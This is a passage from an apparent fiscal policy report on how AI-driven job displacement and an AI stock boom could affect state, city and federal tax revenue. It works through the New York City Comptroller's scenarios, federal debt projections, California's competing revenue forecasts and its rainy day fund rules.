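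The figures per head may understate these governments' total losses. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022) compared robots with Chinese imports, which also destroyed many American factory jobs, and found that only robots led to a sizable fall in local population. A government that loses 5 percent of its revenue per head and 5 percent of its residents loses almost 10 percent of its total revenue. It has fewer pupils to teach but still has the same school buildings, roads and pension debts.

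*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found that American occupations with higher pay and longer education tend to be more exposed to AI and less exposed to robots. A state with a progressive income tax would lose more revenue if these workers lost their pay than if lower-paid workers did, though higher-paid workers also tend to have more savings and more choice of new jobs. The robots study is therefore a poor guide to how much revenue a particular state would lose to AI.

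### Mixed results in Europe

*Automation and taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2024) compares national tax revenue in 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016 with the spread of industrial robots and of computers and communications equipment. It examines taxes on labour, capital (including property) and goods separately.

Up to 2007, countries where robots spread faster collected less tax overall, particularly on capital, but their revenue from taxes on labour showed no statistically clear fall. The effect of robots disappeared when measured over the whole period. Computers and communications equipment had a weak negative effect on total revenue throughout.

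In the paper's regression, an increase of one standard deviation in robots per hour worked corresponds to a fall of about 7 percent in total revenue. The paper's text gives the fall as 0.07 percent, but the regression measures revenue in logarithms, and the coefficient is −0.069. The larger figure also fits the paper's other results better. Taxes on capital fell by 1.1 percentage points of GDP, about a twelfth of their average of 13.3 percent. So the early effect of robots was substantial, although the paper calls it small.

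The comparison also holds total wages and capital income constant, so it leaves out the most direct route, in which automation lowers wages and lower wages bring in less tax. The paper separately estimates that when a country's total labour income is 1 percent lower, its tax revenue is about 0.46 percent lower.

Hötte and colleagues conclude that worries about public budgets are short-sighted if they rest only on the early years of a technology, because new jobs later make up for the lost ones. That is a reasonable reading for a national government. An American state would find it harder to wait, because the early phase in their data lasted 13 years and most states have to balance their budgets every year or two. When a worker moves from a declining state to a growing one, the national government also keeps the tax, while the state the worker left loses it. That difference may explain much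 of the contrast with the American study.

Computers resemble AI more than robots do, because they take over mental work. They affected revenue less than robots did in the early years, but their effect did not fade.

### The case that the worry is overstated

ITIF argued in May 2026 that AI will not destroy the tax base, on the grounds that growth will outpace any fall in the labour share, that the share has been stable for decades, and that displaced workers will find new jobs.

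It supports the first with a simple model. National tax revenue starts at $4.7 trillion with the labour share at 57 percent, and a year of economic growth raises revenue to $4.9 trillion. To cancel that increase, the labour share would have to drop to about 52 percent in a single year. To keep revenue below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21 percent.

The arithmetic is sound, but checking whether revenue falls in dollars is too easy a test. Revenue that stays at $4.7 trillion for ten years buys about 22 percent less if prices rise 2.5 percent a year, and a state with flat revenue would have cut services long before its revenue fell in dollars. A better test compares revenue with what the government would have collected if the labour share had stayed stable. In ITIF's model, a five-point fall in that share costs roughly $0.2 trillion in the first year,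 or about 4 percent of revenue, and the loss recurs every year until the share recovers. The model also overstates the loss because it subtracts the lost tax on wages without adding the tax on higher profits. At the national level, that tax would recover a large part of the loss.

The second premise, that the labour share is stable, was fair in 2023 but is weaker now. ITIF calculates that the share fell by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over 73 years. Since 2023, the Bureau's separate series has reached new lows in the second and third quarters of 2026. One bad year would not outweigh seven decades of data, but if the labour share kept falling at the past year's estimated rate of 0.9 points, it would reach ITIF's five-point drop in under six years.

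Evidence on the third premise differs by country. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reviews the main studies. In Germany, areas with many robots had no net loss of jobs, because business services hired as factories cut back. In the United States, areas with more robots had lower employment and wages. Some American workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade moved onto disability benefits, which costs the government money in addition to the lost tax.

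AI may weaken the German route in particular. Business services took in the workers factories let go, and that sector is now among those where companies use AI most. Workers leaving it would need another growing sector, perhaps health care or construction. ITIF replies in general terms that new technologies have always created occupations nobody foresaw, which has been true so far.

Even if everyone finds equally well-paid work, a state can lose tax revenue if the new jobs are in other states. Faber and colleagues' finding on population suggests that in areas with many robots, much of the adjustment came from changes in where people lived. This would appear as a success in ITIF's national figures, even though it would be a loss for the state the workers left or never moved to.

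ITIF is probably right that the national tax base will not collapse in a year or two. Its argument applies much less to a state such as Massachusetts, which has many jobs exposed to AI and only a small share of the country's customers.

### What bond investors appear to price

States and cities borrow by selling bonds, and the yield is the yearly return that investors demand for holding them. If investors expect AI to damage a place's finances, they should demand a higher yield on its bonds. One extra percentage point on $100 million of debt costs a city $1 million more a year.

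*Artificial intelligence and local debt*, an OECD paper by Dougherty and Makridis (2026), describes a 2025 study by Andreadis and colleagues that measured AI activity in American counties by the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills. Counties with a higher share had lower yields on their debt. Productivity was higher there, educated workers moved in and property values rose, which enlarged the local tax base. Dougherty and Makridis found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis for the United States.

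They then repeated the analysis in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Spain and Sweden and got the opposite result. Across all places and years together, a share of AI jobs one percentage point higher went with a yield 1.64 points higher. When they compared places within the same country and removed changes common to each year, the difference fell to 0.129 points and was not statistically significant, though it grew and became significant when they added controls such as unemployment and economic growth. When they compared each region only with itself over time, the relationship turned negative, as in the United States, but was not statistically significant.

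The sample has only 152 observations, nine of them from Belgium, so the result is fragile. A one-point rise is also very large, since AI jobs made up only about 2 percent of advertisements in 2024. Investors might react less to local conditions outside the United States because many European cities borrow through shared agencies or with a guarantee from a higher level of government, and some national systems reduce a region's grants when its own tax revenue rises.

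Neither result shows what investors think about lost wages. A county with many advertisements for AI engineers is gaining jobs from AI, and the accountants and call-centre staff whom AI might replace could be in other counties. Bond yields also measure the risk that a government will default. A state that closes schools to balance its budget is still a safe borrower, so its yields could stay low throughout a long fall in revenue.

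## Building scenarios for revenue under different AI outcomes

Labour data do not yet show whether AI will replace well-paid workers, disappoint its investors or do neither, so a budget office has to plan for several outcomes. The usual method is to write a few scenarios, each with consistent assumptions about growth, jobs and share prices, and calculate the tax revenue under each. The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected chief financial officer, published a worked example in May 2026 that other governments could copy.

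### From national scenarios to city taxes

The Comptroller's staff worked in four steps.

1. They took four national scenarios from Moody's Analytics' *Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (2026), the work of an economic research firm. In the baseline, the "AI-Empowered Economy", AI raises productivity gradually and disrupts little. In "AI Falls Flat", companies find they have invested too much and share prices drop. In "Job Replacement", employers adopt AI quickly and cut staff faster than new jobs appear. In "Productivity Boon", output, pay and employment rise together, as they did in the late 1990s.
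2. They added a fifth scenario, "AI Shockwave", in which AI replaces routine work in finance, law, customer service and administration faster than the workers can find other jobs. Private employers across the country cut 5.4 million jobs by mid-2028, nearly 2 million of them in industries that mostly use offices.
3. They gave each scenario a probability. Moody's had put the baseline at 40 percent, and they moved five points of that to AI Shockwave because AI investment and computing use had grown so fast since the start of the year. They left AI Falls Flat at 25 percent, reasoning that faster investment does nothing to ease the limits on energy and finance that could end the boom.
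4. They ran each scenario through their models of the city's economy, which estimate jobs, wages, Wall Street profits and tax revenue for each year to 2030.

The estimates cover taxes on personal income, business income, sales, property sales and mortgages. These taxes bring in $43.6 billion in fiscal 2026, about half of the city's tax revenue. The estimates leave out the property tax, which responds to the economy only after a delay.

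| Scenario | Probability | Change in national labour share, 2025 to 2030 | Yearly growth in share prices | City taxes compared with baseline, total to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy (baseline) | 35 percent | −0.7 points | 5.1 percent | – |
| AI Falls Flat | 25 percent | −0.6 points | 2.4 percent | −$9 billion |
| Job Replacement | 20 percent | −0.7 points | 3.7 percent | −$5.5 billion |
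| Productivity Boon | 15 percent | −0.3 points | 9.0 percent | +$8 billion |
| AI Shockwave | 5 percent | −1.5 points | 2.2 percent | −$14 billion |

The baseline already includes a fall in the labour share and a decline in Wall Street profits from their 2025 peak to $47.2 billion in 2027. The last column therefore shows how far each scenario departs from what the city expects, not the total effect of AI.

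### Why the average gap is a poor guide

Multiplying each gap by its probability and adding the results gives the average gap, in billions of dollars:

(0.25 × −9) + (0.20 × −5.5) + (0.15 × 8) + (0.05 × −14) = −2.25 − 1.10 + 1.20 − 0.70 = −2.85

The city should therefore expect to collect about $2.9 billion less over five years than the baseline of $229 billion, a shortfall of a little over 1 percent. That figure is a reasonable correction to a central forecast but a bad basis for deciding how much to save, because no scenario produces a gap of that size.

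The average is small partly because the gains in Productivity Boon offset some of the losses in other scenarios. Only one scenario can happen, though, so the city could not use those gains to cover a loss. The three scenarios with losses have a combined probability of 50 percent and an average loss of $8.1 billion.

Averaging the scenarios also hides the timing of shortfalls. The weighted average gap for fiscal 2027 is $0.9 billion, but in the AI Falls Flat scenario the city is $4.2 billion short that year. If the city had prepared only for the average, it would have to find another $3.3 billion within months.

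The probabilities are more useful for estimating how much of the range a given reserve would cover. A $5.5 billion reserve would cover the city's full loss in scenarios with a combined probability of 70 percent, and a $9 billion reserve would raise that to 95 percent. The Comptroller wants a reserve of about $13.5 billion, which is close to the loss in the AI Shockwave scenario.

### A sharp fall and a long stall

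The yearly gaps, in billions of dollars, show how differently the losses arrive.

| Fiscal year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Falls Flat | −0.2 | −4.2 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Job Replacement | 0 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| Productivity Boon | +0.1 | +1.3 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| AI Shockwave | 0 | −1.1 | −3.8 | −5.0 | −4.5 |

In AI Falls Flat, share prices fall by nearly 35 percent and the country has a brief recession. Moody's Analytics estimated that AI would add half a percentage point to American growth in 2026, more than half of it because shareholders spend more when their shares rise. A crash would remove that spending along with AI investment. In this scenario, Wall Street's profits in 2026 are $18.5 billion below the baseline. City revenue drops by 8 percent in fiscal 2027, then recovers to within about 1 percent of the baseline by 2030.

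The Job Replacement scenario does less damage at first. Wall Street earns more than in the baseline every year, business taxes hold up, and most of the loss is in personal income tax. Revenue stays at about $44 billion for three years and then grows again, but in 2030 it is still 4.5 percent below the baseline. Because revenue never falls from one year to the next, an analyst watching only for a decline would miss this shortfall.

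In the last year of the projection, revenue in Job Replacement grows at the same rate as in the baseline, so the gap stops widening but doesn't close. If it stayed at $2.2 billion a year while the gap in the crash scenario closed, Job Replacement would have cost the city more than the crash by fiscal 2032. The crash resembles State A in the first section, whose reserve covered its slumps. Job Replacement is closer to State B, because savings can only postpone the adjustment.

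By 2030, total wages are about 2 percent below the baseline after the crash and 2.5 percent below it in Job Replacement, yet the gap in tax revenue is almost four times as large in Job Replacement. Capital gains are a likely reason. After a crash, share prices climb from a low point, so investors have new gains to realise. In Job Replacement, shares start strongly and then weaken as unemployment holds back spending.

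The crash scenario may be too mild. California's income tax revenue fell by about a quarter after a drop in share prices in 2022 that was smaller than the scenario assumes. New York's estimate includes sales tax, which is steadier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The Comptroller reports that the city lost a total of 16 percent of a year's tax revenue in past downturns, which would be $13.5 billion on current revenue, compared with $9 billion in the scenario. Part of that gap may be because the estimate leaves out property tax.

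### Four scenarios for the federal government

In July 2026, Dynan and colleagues did a similar exercise for federal debt over 30 years. They assumed that Congress would leave tax and spending rules alone, and they compared each result with the Congressional Budget Office's projection, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years |
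|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth, from both work and capital | 49 points lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The richest fifth, from both work and capital | 49 points lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

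Debt falls further when inequality rises because the richest fifth pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. Losing 2 percent of workers does not change the result because the paper assumes that others make up the lost work, for example by working longer hours.

In the last scenario the economy grows much faster, but the government ends up no better off, because it taxes the extra income at only 15 percent. To reach that rate, Dynan and colleagues started with new investment that earns an ordinary return, which they took to face a tax of about 10 percent. For existing assets and unusually high profits, they combined the 21 percent corporate tax with a 9 percent tax on gains:

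1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.21) = 0.28

The 9 percent rate is a third of the richest fifth's usual rate, because many owners put off selling or leave their shares to heirs. The 15 percent rate is the average of 10 and 28 percent, which is 19 percent, lowered to allow for tax evasion. If the extra income had gone to both labour and capital, debt would have been 94 points lower instead of 49, so the shift to capital cancels almost half of the improvement.

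A state would get different results from the same four scenarios. Because it has to balance its budget, a shortfall would lead to tax increases or service cuts instead of debt, and faster growth would do less to ease pressure on its spending.

Rising inequality might help a state with a progressive income tax more than it helps the federal government. The average federal tax rate includes payroll taxes, and high earners stop paying Social Security tax on wages above a cap. But the state would then depend on even fewer people for its revenue.

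In this exercise, job losses would hurt a state more than they hurt the federal government, because the people who make up the lost work may live in other states. The state may also have to pay part of the displaced workers' health care through Medicaid.

In the scenario where income shifts to capital, a state would collect even less of the new income. Reducing California's top rate of 13.3 percent to one third of its value, as Dynan and colleagues did for federal tax, gives an effective rate of about 4.4 percent on gains, and the state can collect it only from residents.

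Even the federal improvement may be smaller than these figures imply. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the deficit by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036. They expect AI-specific effects, such as longer lives, to offset some of that reduction, possibly more than half.

### Small changes in the labour share

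The Comptroller's scenarios barely test whether a shift of income from wages to capital would damage the city's finances. In Job Replacement, the labour share falls by 0.7 points, the same as in the baseline, and the city loses money because the economy has fewer jobs and grows more slowly. Even in AI Shockwave, the labour share falls by only 1.5 points in five years. At the past year's pace, it would fall by more than that in two years, though the two figures use different measures.

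Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled much larger shifts in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their three paths to 2030, AI takes over or speeds up a growing share of the tasks in "cognitive" occupations (managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers). People who lose those jobs look for others, mostly in fields such as construction and care. The paths differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely employers use it, and how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation. The labour share starts at 60 percent, and the other figures compare 2030 with an economy without AI.

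| | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Labour share | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations | −0.3 percent | −4.6 percent | −31.0 percent |
| Capital income | +3.1 percent | +18.9 percent | +81.4 percent |

The Comptroller's worst case is thus milder for the labour share than either the middle path here or what the public seems to expect. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was a labour share of 57.2 percent in 2030, a fall of 2.8 points.

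A budget office can apply the extreme path to its own taxes. Suppose a state would collect 100 without AI: 60 from pay in cognitive occupations, 15 from other pay and 25 from capital. On the extreme path, cognitive pay falls by 31 percent, and the paper's figures imply that other pay rises by about 53 percent. Revenue from pay then drops from 75 to about 64. If revenue from capital rises in line with capital income, from 25 to 45, the state collects about 110, and 41 percent of it comes from capital. If all the extra capital income goes to people and funds the state can't tax, the state collects about 89. The economy is 32 percent larger in both cases, so even 110 would be a smaller share of income than the state would collect without AI.

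This calculation probably understates the loss of wage tax revenue, because the model gives everyone in an occupational group the same wage and so includes no highly paid engineers. The model also leaves out business cycles and financial crises, and GDP rises on all three of its paths. In AI Shockwave, by contrast, job losses reduce consumer spending and GDP grows by only 1.5 percent a year. Whether mass displacement comes with a boom or a slump matters at least as much for revenue as the labour share, so an analyst should test both cases.

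### What happens after 2030

A five-year horizon is normal for a city budget but short for projecting the effects of AI. Almost all of the difference between Korinek and colleagues' three paths appears after 2027. The Comptroller's projection also ends before property tax revenue would fall. In AI Shockwave, the city has 145,000 fewer office jobs than in the baseline at the end of 2030. Many companies would still be paying rent on leases signed years earlier. As those leases ended, office buildings would lose value and their owners would pay less property tax.

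Productivity Boon has the opposite problem, because it ends while times are still good. Share prices rise by more than half in five years and Wall Street's profits reach $71 billion. Moody's compares this scenario to the late 1990s. A city that counted the full $8 billion as a gain would repeat the mistake California made then.

Longer projections can produce larger losses. New York's worst loss is about 6 percent over five years. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* simulates six scenarios for an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower, and the cost of supporting displaced workers raises the worst loss to 28 percent.

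### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities are judgements, and they already vary. One Moody's Analytics slide from February 2026 gives the job loss scenario a 20 percent chance, and another gives it 15 percent. The slides put the baseline at 45 percent, while the Comptroller's staff started from a Moody's figure of 40 percent. The assumptions also differ, with share prices falling by about 25 percent in the slides and by nearly 35 percent in the city's version. The Comptroller's staff drew up their scenarios before the war in Iran and this spring's rise in share prices.

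Some of these differences hardly matter. Moving five points from Job Replacement to the baseline changes the average gap from $2.9 billion to $2.6 billion. But tripling the chance of AI Shockwave to 15 percent, with the extra ten points taken from the baseline, raises the average gap to almost $4.3 billion. The loss in that scenario is $14 billion whatever its probability, which is a good reason to plan around the losses and treat the probabilities as rough.

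Dynan and colleagues declined to give probabilities, calling the task "exceedingly difficult". They suggest looking for policies that would help in several scenarios, starting them on a small scale, and perhaps writing laws that take effect automatically once unemployment or the capital share passes a set level. That approach works for a training programme, but a budget office deciding how many billions to save has to judge, at least implicitly, how likely a loss is. California's Legislative Analyst's Office builds that judgement into its main forecast, which assumes some of the recent income tax gains will reverse because the stock market looks unsustainable, according to text published by YubaNet, a local news site.

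Surveying many people is one way to rely less on a single office's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The survey ended in February 2026, so its answers are at least nine months old. The survey defines its scenarios by what AI can do, so a city would still have to estimate how quickly its banks and law firms would adopt the technology.

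### A crash and job losses at the same time

In the Moody's scenarios, a crash happens because AI disappoints, while job losses happen because it works, so the two look like alternatives. None of the Comptroller's scenarios combines the full crash with the heaviest job losses. AI Shockwave includes a fall in share prices, but Wall Street's profits never drop below $41 billion a year, compared with a low of $33 billion in AI Falls Flat.

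Job losses and a fall in share prices could easily happen together if AI became both capable and cheap, a case that RAND modelled. Employers would have a strong incentive to replace staff, while AI developers and many of the firms that compete with them would earn little profit. Shares that investors had priced for large profits would fall.

Adding the yearly gaps in the city's AI Falls Flat and Job Replacement scenarios gives a rough combined loss of $14.4 billion. AI Shockwave has the same total loss, but only $1.1 billion of it comes in fiscal 2027, compared with $4.3 billion for the other two combined. Adding AI Falls Flat to AI Shockwave gives roughly $23.3 billion. That sum counts some of the market's fall twice, but it also leaves out the chance that employers would cut staff faster during a crash.

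Treating the five scenarios as alternatives assigns no probability to a crash and job losses happening together. The Comptroller puts the chance of a crash at 25 percent and the combined chance of the two job loss scenarios at 25 percent. If the two risks were independent, the chance of both would be about 6 percent, slightly higher than the chance of the AI Shockwave scenario. In the worse version of this combination, the city would be $6.5 billion short in fiscal 2028, or about 14 percent of what it expects to collect from these taxes that year.

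## Forecasting and saving during a stock market boom

A budget office can work with several scenarios, but a legislature has to base its budget on one revenue forecast. In California, the governor's finance department and the Legislative Analyst's Office each forecast revenue, and since November 2025 they have disagreed about whether to allow for a crash in AI shares. For most of that time, the state has collected more than either expected. A wrong forecast does less harm to a state that has saved more, so a state has reason to decide on its forecast and the size of its reserve together.

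### Two forecasts of one boom

California's June 2025 budget assumed that tariffs would hurt the economy and revenue would fall in 2025-26. By the autumn, income tax collections were growing at double-digit rates. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) attributed the growth to enthusiasm about AI and warned that the stock market looked overheated. Shares were expensive compared with their likely returns, investors were borrowing much more to buy them, and households were more heavily invested in shares than at any time in at least 70 years. In the past, such signs had pointed to a downturn within a couple of years.

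The office set its forecast below what recent collections implied and described the difference as insurance. It did not predict a crash, and its forecast was still tens of billions of dollars above what the state would collect if shares fell sharply. Even this cautious forecast raised expected revenue by $11 billion over three budget years. But the state constitution reserves part of any extra revenue for schools, savings and debt payments, which took more than $10 billion of the $11 billion, and other costs rose by almost $6 billion. As a result, the expected deficit for 2026-27 grew from about $13 billion to $18 billion.

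In January 2026 the finance department raised its revenue forecast for the same three years by $42 billion and put the deficit at $3 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) explains why that deficit was about $15 billion smaller than the office's own estimate. The department expected almost $30 billion more revenue than the office did, but that revenue would trigger about $13 billion more in constitutional spending, and the department's other cost estimates were a couple of billion dollars higher. The governor's own documents named a fall in share prices as the main risk, so both sides recognized the danger but disagreed about whether to include it in the forecast.

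The table shows the forecasts from that point on. The revenue column covers 2024-25 to 2026-27 and adds each later revision to the January figure. Its figures are approximate because some revisions cover only the three largest taxes.

| Forecast | Revenue compared with the June 2025 budget | Deficit in the next budget | Yearly deficit after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative Analyst, November 2025 | +$11bn | $18bn | About $35bn |
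| Finance department, January 2026 | +$42bn | $3bn | $22bn to $27bn |
| Legislative Analyst, February 2026 | +$47bn | – | About $35bn |
| Legislative Analyst, 7 May 2026 | +$67bn | – | – |
| Finance department, 14 May 2026 | +$59bn | None, after using reserves | About $10bn |
| Legislative Analyst, November 2026 | – | $2bn | Over $15bn |
| The same, with a crash in 2027 | – | – | Over $30bn |

The Legislative Analyst's Office reported that collections in December 2025 and January 2026 beat the governor's forecast by about $6 billion. In response, it raised its revenue estimate for 2025-26 to $8.1 billion above the governor's but kept its 2026-27 estimate $3.4 billion below, according to Sisney's *LAO upgrades state revenue estimates a lot*. CalTax's *Revenue Now $25 Billion Ahead of January Budget Proposal’s Projections* (2026) reports that income tax payments in April were nearly 50 percent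 higher than a year earlier. The Legislative Analyst's Office had seen comparable growth only a handful of times, including in 2000 and 2021, and it advised lawmakers to budget "as if we are at or near a revenue peak".

The finance department's May forecast assumed that share prices would grow more slowly, without a crash. It put the S&P 500 just above 7,000 for the rest of 2026 and at about 7,100 in 2027. Sisney (2026) pointed out in *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates* that the index closed at 7,409 the day after the department published its forecast, so the department was being cautious by the market's standards. The department expected capital gains to fall gradually to 5 percent of personal income by 2031, a gentler decline than followed any of California's last three booms.

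The Legislative Analyst's Office later estimated that its November 2025 forecast was about $56 billion too low over three years. The finance department's January forecast was about $17 billion too low. The department has been closer so far, but one run of good years can't settle which approach is better, because a forecast that allows for a crash will look too low in every year without one. The office had also said in November 2025 that revenue would very likely beat its forecast if no downturn came, and that lawmakers should then treat the extra money as temporary.

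### The outlook of November 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed his last budget in June 2026, saying it would balance for two years and halve later deficits. Yu reports that it relied largely on revenue from the AI boom to delay major cuts to health services, especially for undocumented immigrants. Revenue kept exceeding the forecast, and by November the Legislative Analyst's Office expected nearly $15 billion more in 2026-27 than the budget had assumed, according to EconoTimes' *California’s Revenue Boom Fails to Resolve Long-Term Budget Imbalance* (2026).

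In its 18 November outlook, the office assumes that this improvement will reverse from 2027-28. It therefore projects a $2 billion deficit at the end of 2027-28, which would be the fifth year in a row that lawmakers have had to close a gap, and deficits of more than $15 billion a year from 2028-29. Gabriel Petek, who heads the office, told reporters that closing a $15 billion gap would require cancelling roughly every expansion of services since 2019-20, or a new tax bigger than the existing one on top earners.

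The outlook also includes a scenario in which the stock market peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027. In that scenario, revenue falls more than $130 billion below the main forecast over the period, and yearly deficits exceed $30 billion, reaching about $35 billion by 2028-29. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects that reserves and borrowing would run out and that the state would almost certainly need large, lasting cuts or tax increases within a couple of years.

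Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will present his first budget in January 2027, with a new forecast from the finance department. If the department again leaves out the risk of a stock market crash, lawmakers will have to choose between two very different starting points for the budget, as they did in 2026.

### Falling shares and new listings

Technology shares have already fallen from their peak. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). It closed slightly lower again on 4 December. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). LAist's *California budget analyst warns stock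 market crash poses risk of ballooning deficit* (2026) linked the fall in shares of Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, to the budget analyst's warning.

The direct cost so far is modest. California collects about $14 billion a year in withholding on stock pay at ten large technology companies. If their shares stayed 12 percent lower, the state would lose about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the general fund.

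The loss of capital gains tax would be larger and would come later. Investors who sold in 2026 before October got high prices and will pay the remaining tax on their gains in April 2027, so the state could collect strong revenue that spring even if shares keep falling. As in past downturns, most of the loss from a weak 2027 would come in fiscal year 2027-28, after lawmakers had passed that year's budget.

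New share listings could instead raise revenue. When a company lists, its staff often gain ownership of shares they earned earlier and owe tax on all of them at once. Facebook's 2012 listing, at a value of about $104 billion, brought California about $1.3 billion in tax, according to RTTNews' *California Poised for Tax Windfall From SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs*. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at around $2.5 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to follow. If tax revenue rose in proportion to company value, SpaceX's listing alone would bring in about $31 billion.

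That figure is far too high. The Next Web reports that many SpaceX employees gained ownership of their shares by staying in their jobs, so they have been paying tax on them for years. OpenAI let staff and other holders sell $6.6 billion of shares before any listing. The state can now tax mostly the gain since the shares were last taxed, and it can't collect that tax until the owners sell. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected revenue from the SpaceX listing to arrive more slowly and be harder to predict than revenue from earlier listings.

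California sensibly left all three listings out of its May forecast, because the companies had not yet published the filings that would show how much untaxed stock their employees held. Anthropic's listing has since brought in about $1 billion of withholding, half the deficit forecast for 2027-28, but that revenue will not recur in 2028-29. Listings also don't protect the budget against a crash, since companies tend to postpone them when the market falls.

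### The cost of each mistake

A state that overestimates its revenue commits to spending it can't afford and has to reverse it, often during a slump. If the forecast is too low, the state cuts services or raises taxes to meet a shortfall that never happens.

In 2020 California planned for a $54 billion budget problem that did not occur. After the 2021 boom it was too optimistic. General fund spending grew from $146 billion in 2019-20 to $248 billion in the governor's January 2026 proposal, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Policy Areas*. The state had to close budget gaps totalling $125 billion from 2023-24 to 2025-26.

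Revenue forecasts made before crashes have a poor record. The Legislative Analyst's Office compared large upward revisions to forecasts during three booms with the drops in revenue that followed.

| Boom | Upgrade in May | Later fall in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-com | $12bn (2000) | $13bn, or 18 percent, in 2001-02 |
| Housing | $8bn (2006) | $16bn, or 17 percent, in 2008-09 |
| Pandemic | $42bn (2021) | $45bn, or 21 percent, in 2022-23 |

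Each fall was larger than the upgrade before it. Three cases is a small sample, and the office chose them because they ended badly, but it found no asset price boom in this period that faded without a drop in revenue.

How far a forecaster should lean towards caution depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. A standard result from inventory planning, where a shop decides how much to stock before it knows demand, gives a rule:

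Acceptable chance of a shortfall = cost of a needless cut ÷ (cost of a needless cut + cost of overspending)

Suppose a state will collect 240 if a boom lasts, 225 if it slows and 190 if the market crashes. Lawmakers judge that a dollar of emergency cuts does three times as much harm as a dollar of spending withheld unnecessarily. They should then accept up to a 25 percent chance of a shortfall, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 3). The table gives the average harm from each spending plan. The chance of a slowdown is 30 percent in every column, and the boom lasts in the remaining cases.

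| Spending plan | Crash has a 20 percent chance | Crash has a 30 percent chance | 30 percent chance, with a reserve of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 35.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| 225 | 28.5 | 37.5 | 19.5 |
| 240 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 27.0 |

For example, the plan to spend 225 holds back 15 unnecessarily if the boom lasts and overspends by 35 in a crash. With a 20 percent chance of a crash, the average harm is 0.5 × 15 + 0.2 × 35 × 3, or 28.5.

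The middle plan, which resembles the Legislative Analyst's approach, is best when a crash has a 20 percent chance. At 30 percent, the state should budget as if the crash were certain, which would mean deep cuts during a boom. With a reserve of 20, the middle plan is best even at 30 percent. The calculation ignores the cost of building that reserve, but it shows why a state should consider saving and forecasting together, since a state with savings doesn't have to cut services merely because a crash is fairly likely.

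The weight of three is a judgement, and people who use public services may choose a lower one. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Should Voters Approve Proposition 2* objects that money set aside in good years can't meet urgent needs, at a time when federal cuts are hurting many communities. If an overly cautious forecast causes a family to lose health coverage for a year, the revenue that arrives later can't restore that year of coverage.

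California has one tool designed only for the forecasting problem. In 2024 the legislature created an account where the state can hold an expected surplus for up to a year to see whether the money comes in. In May 2026 the governor proposed the first deposit, of $9.7 billion, to be withdrawn in 2027-28. The Legislative Analyst's Office objected that there was no surplus to hold, because the state was drawing on its reserves at the same time. The deposit would mainly help balance the following year's budget.

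### California's deposit rule

Two ballot measures, both called Proposition 2, govern California's main rainy day fund. Voters approved the first in 2014 and the second on 3 November 2026, as LAist's *Californians vote to grow the state’s savings amid AI-driven economic boom* (2026) reports. The new rules apply from the 2027-28 budget year, according to the California Secretary of State's legal text.

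The 2014 rule works in four steps.

1. Each year the state sets aside 1.5 percent of general fund tax revenue. Half goes into the fund and half pays down debts, such as pension debt.
2. The state estimates how much of its revenue comes from tax on capital gains. Anything above 8 percent of general fund tax revenue counts as excess.
3. Schools and community colleges receive their constitutional share of the excess. The rest is again split equally between the fund and debt payments.
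4. Once the fund holds 10 percent of general fund tax revenue, further money must go to infrastructure.

The 2026 measure raises the ceiling to 20 percent. It also requires the state to count capital gains revenue above 10 percent of general fund tax revenue at 1.5 times its actual amount. The example below assumes general fund tax revenue of $250 billion, including $32.5 billion (13 percent) from capital gains, and a school share of 40 percent.

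| | 2014 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set-aside, 1.5 percent of revenue | $3.75bn | $3.75bn |
| Excess gains revenue between 8 and 10 percent | $5bn | $5bn |
| Excess gains revenue above 10 percent | $7.5bn | $7.5bn × 1.5 = $11.25bn |
| Excess left after schools' share | $7.5bn | $9.75bn |
| Deposit in the fund (half of set-aside and remaining excess) | $5.6bn | $6.75bn |
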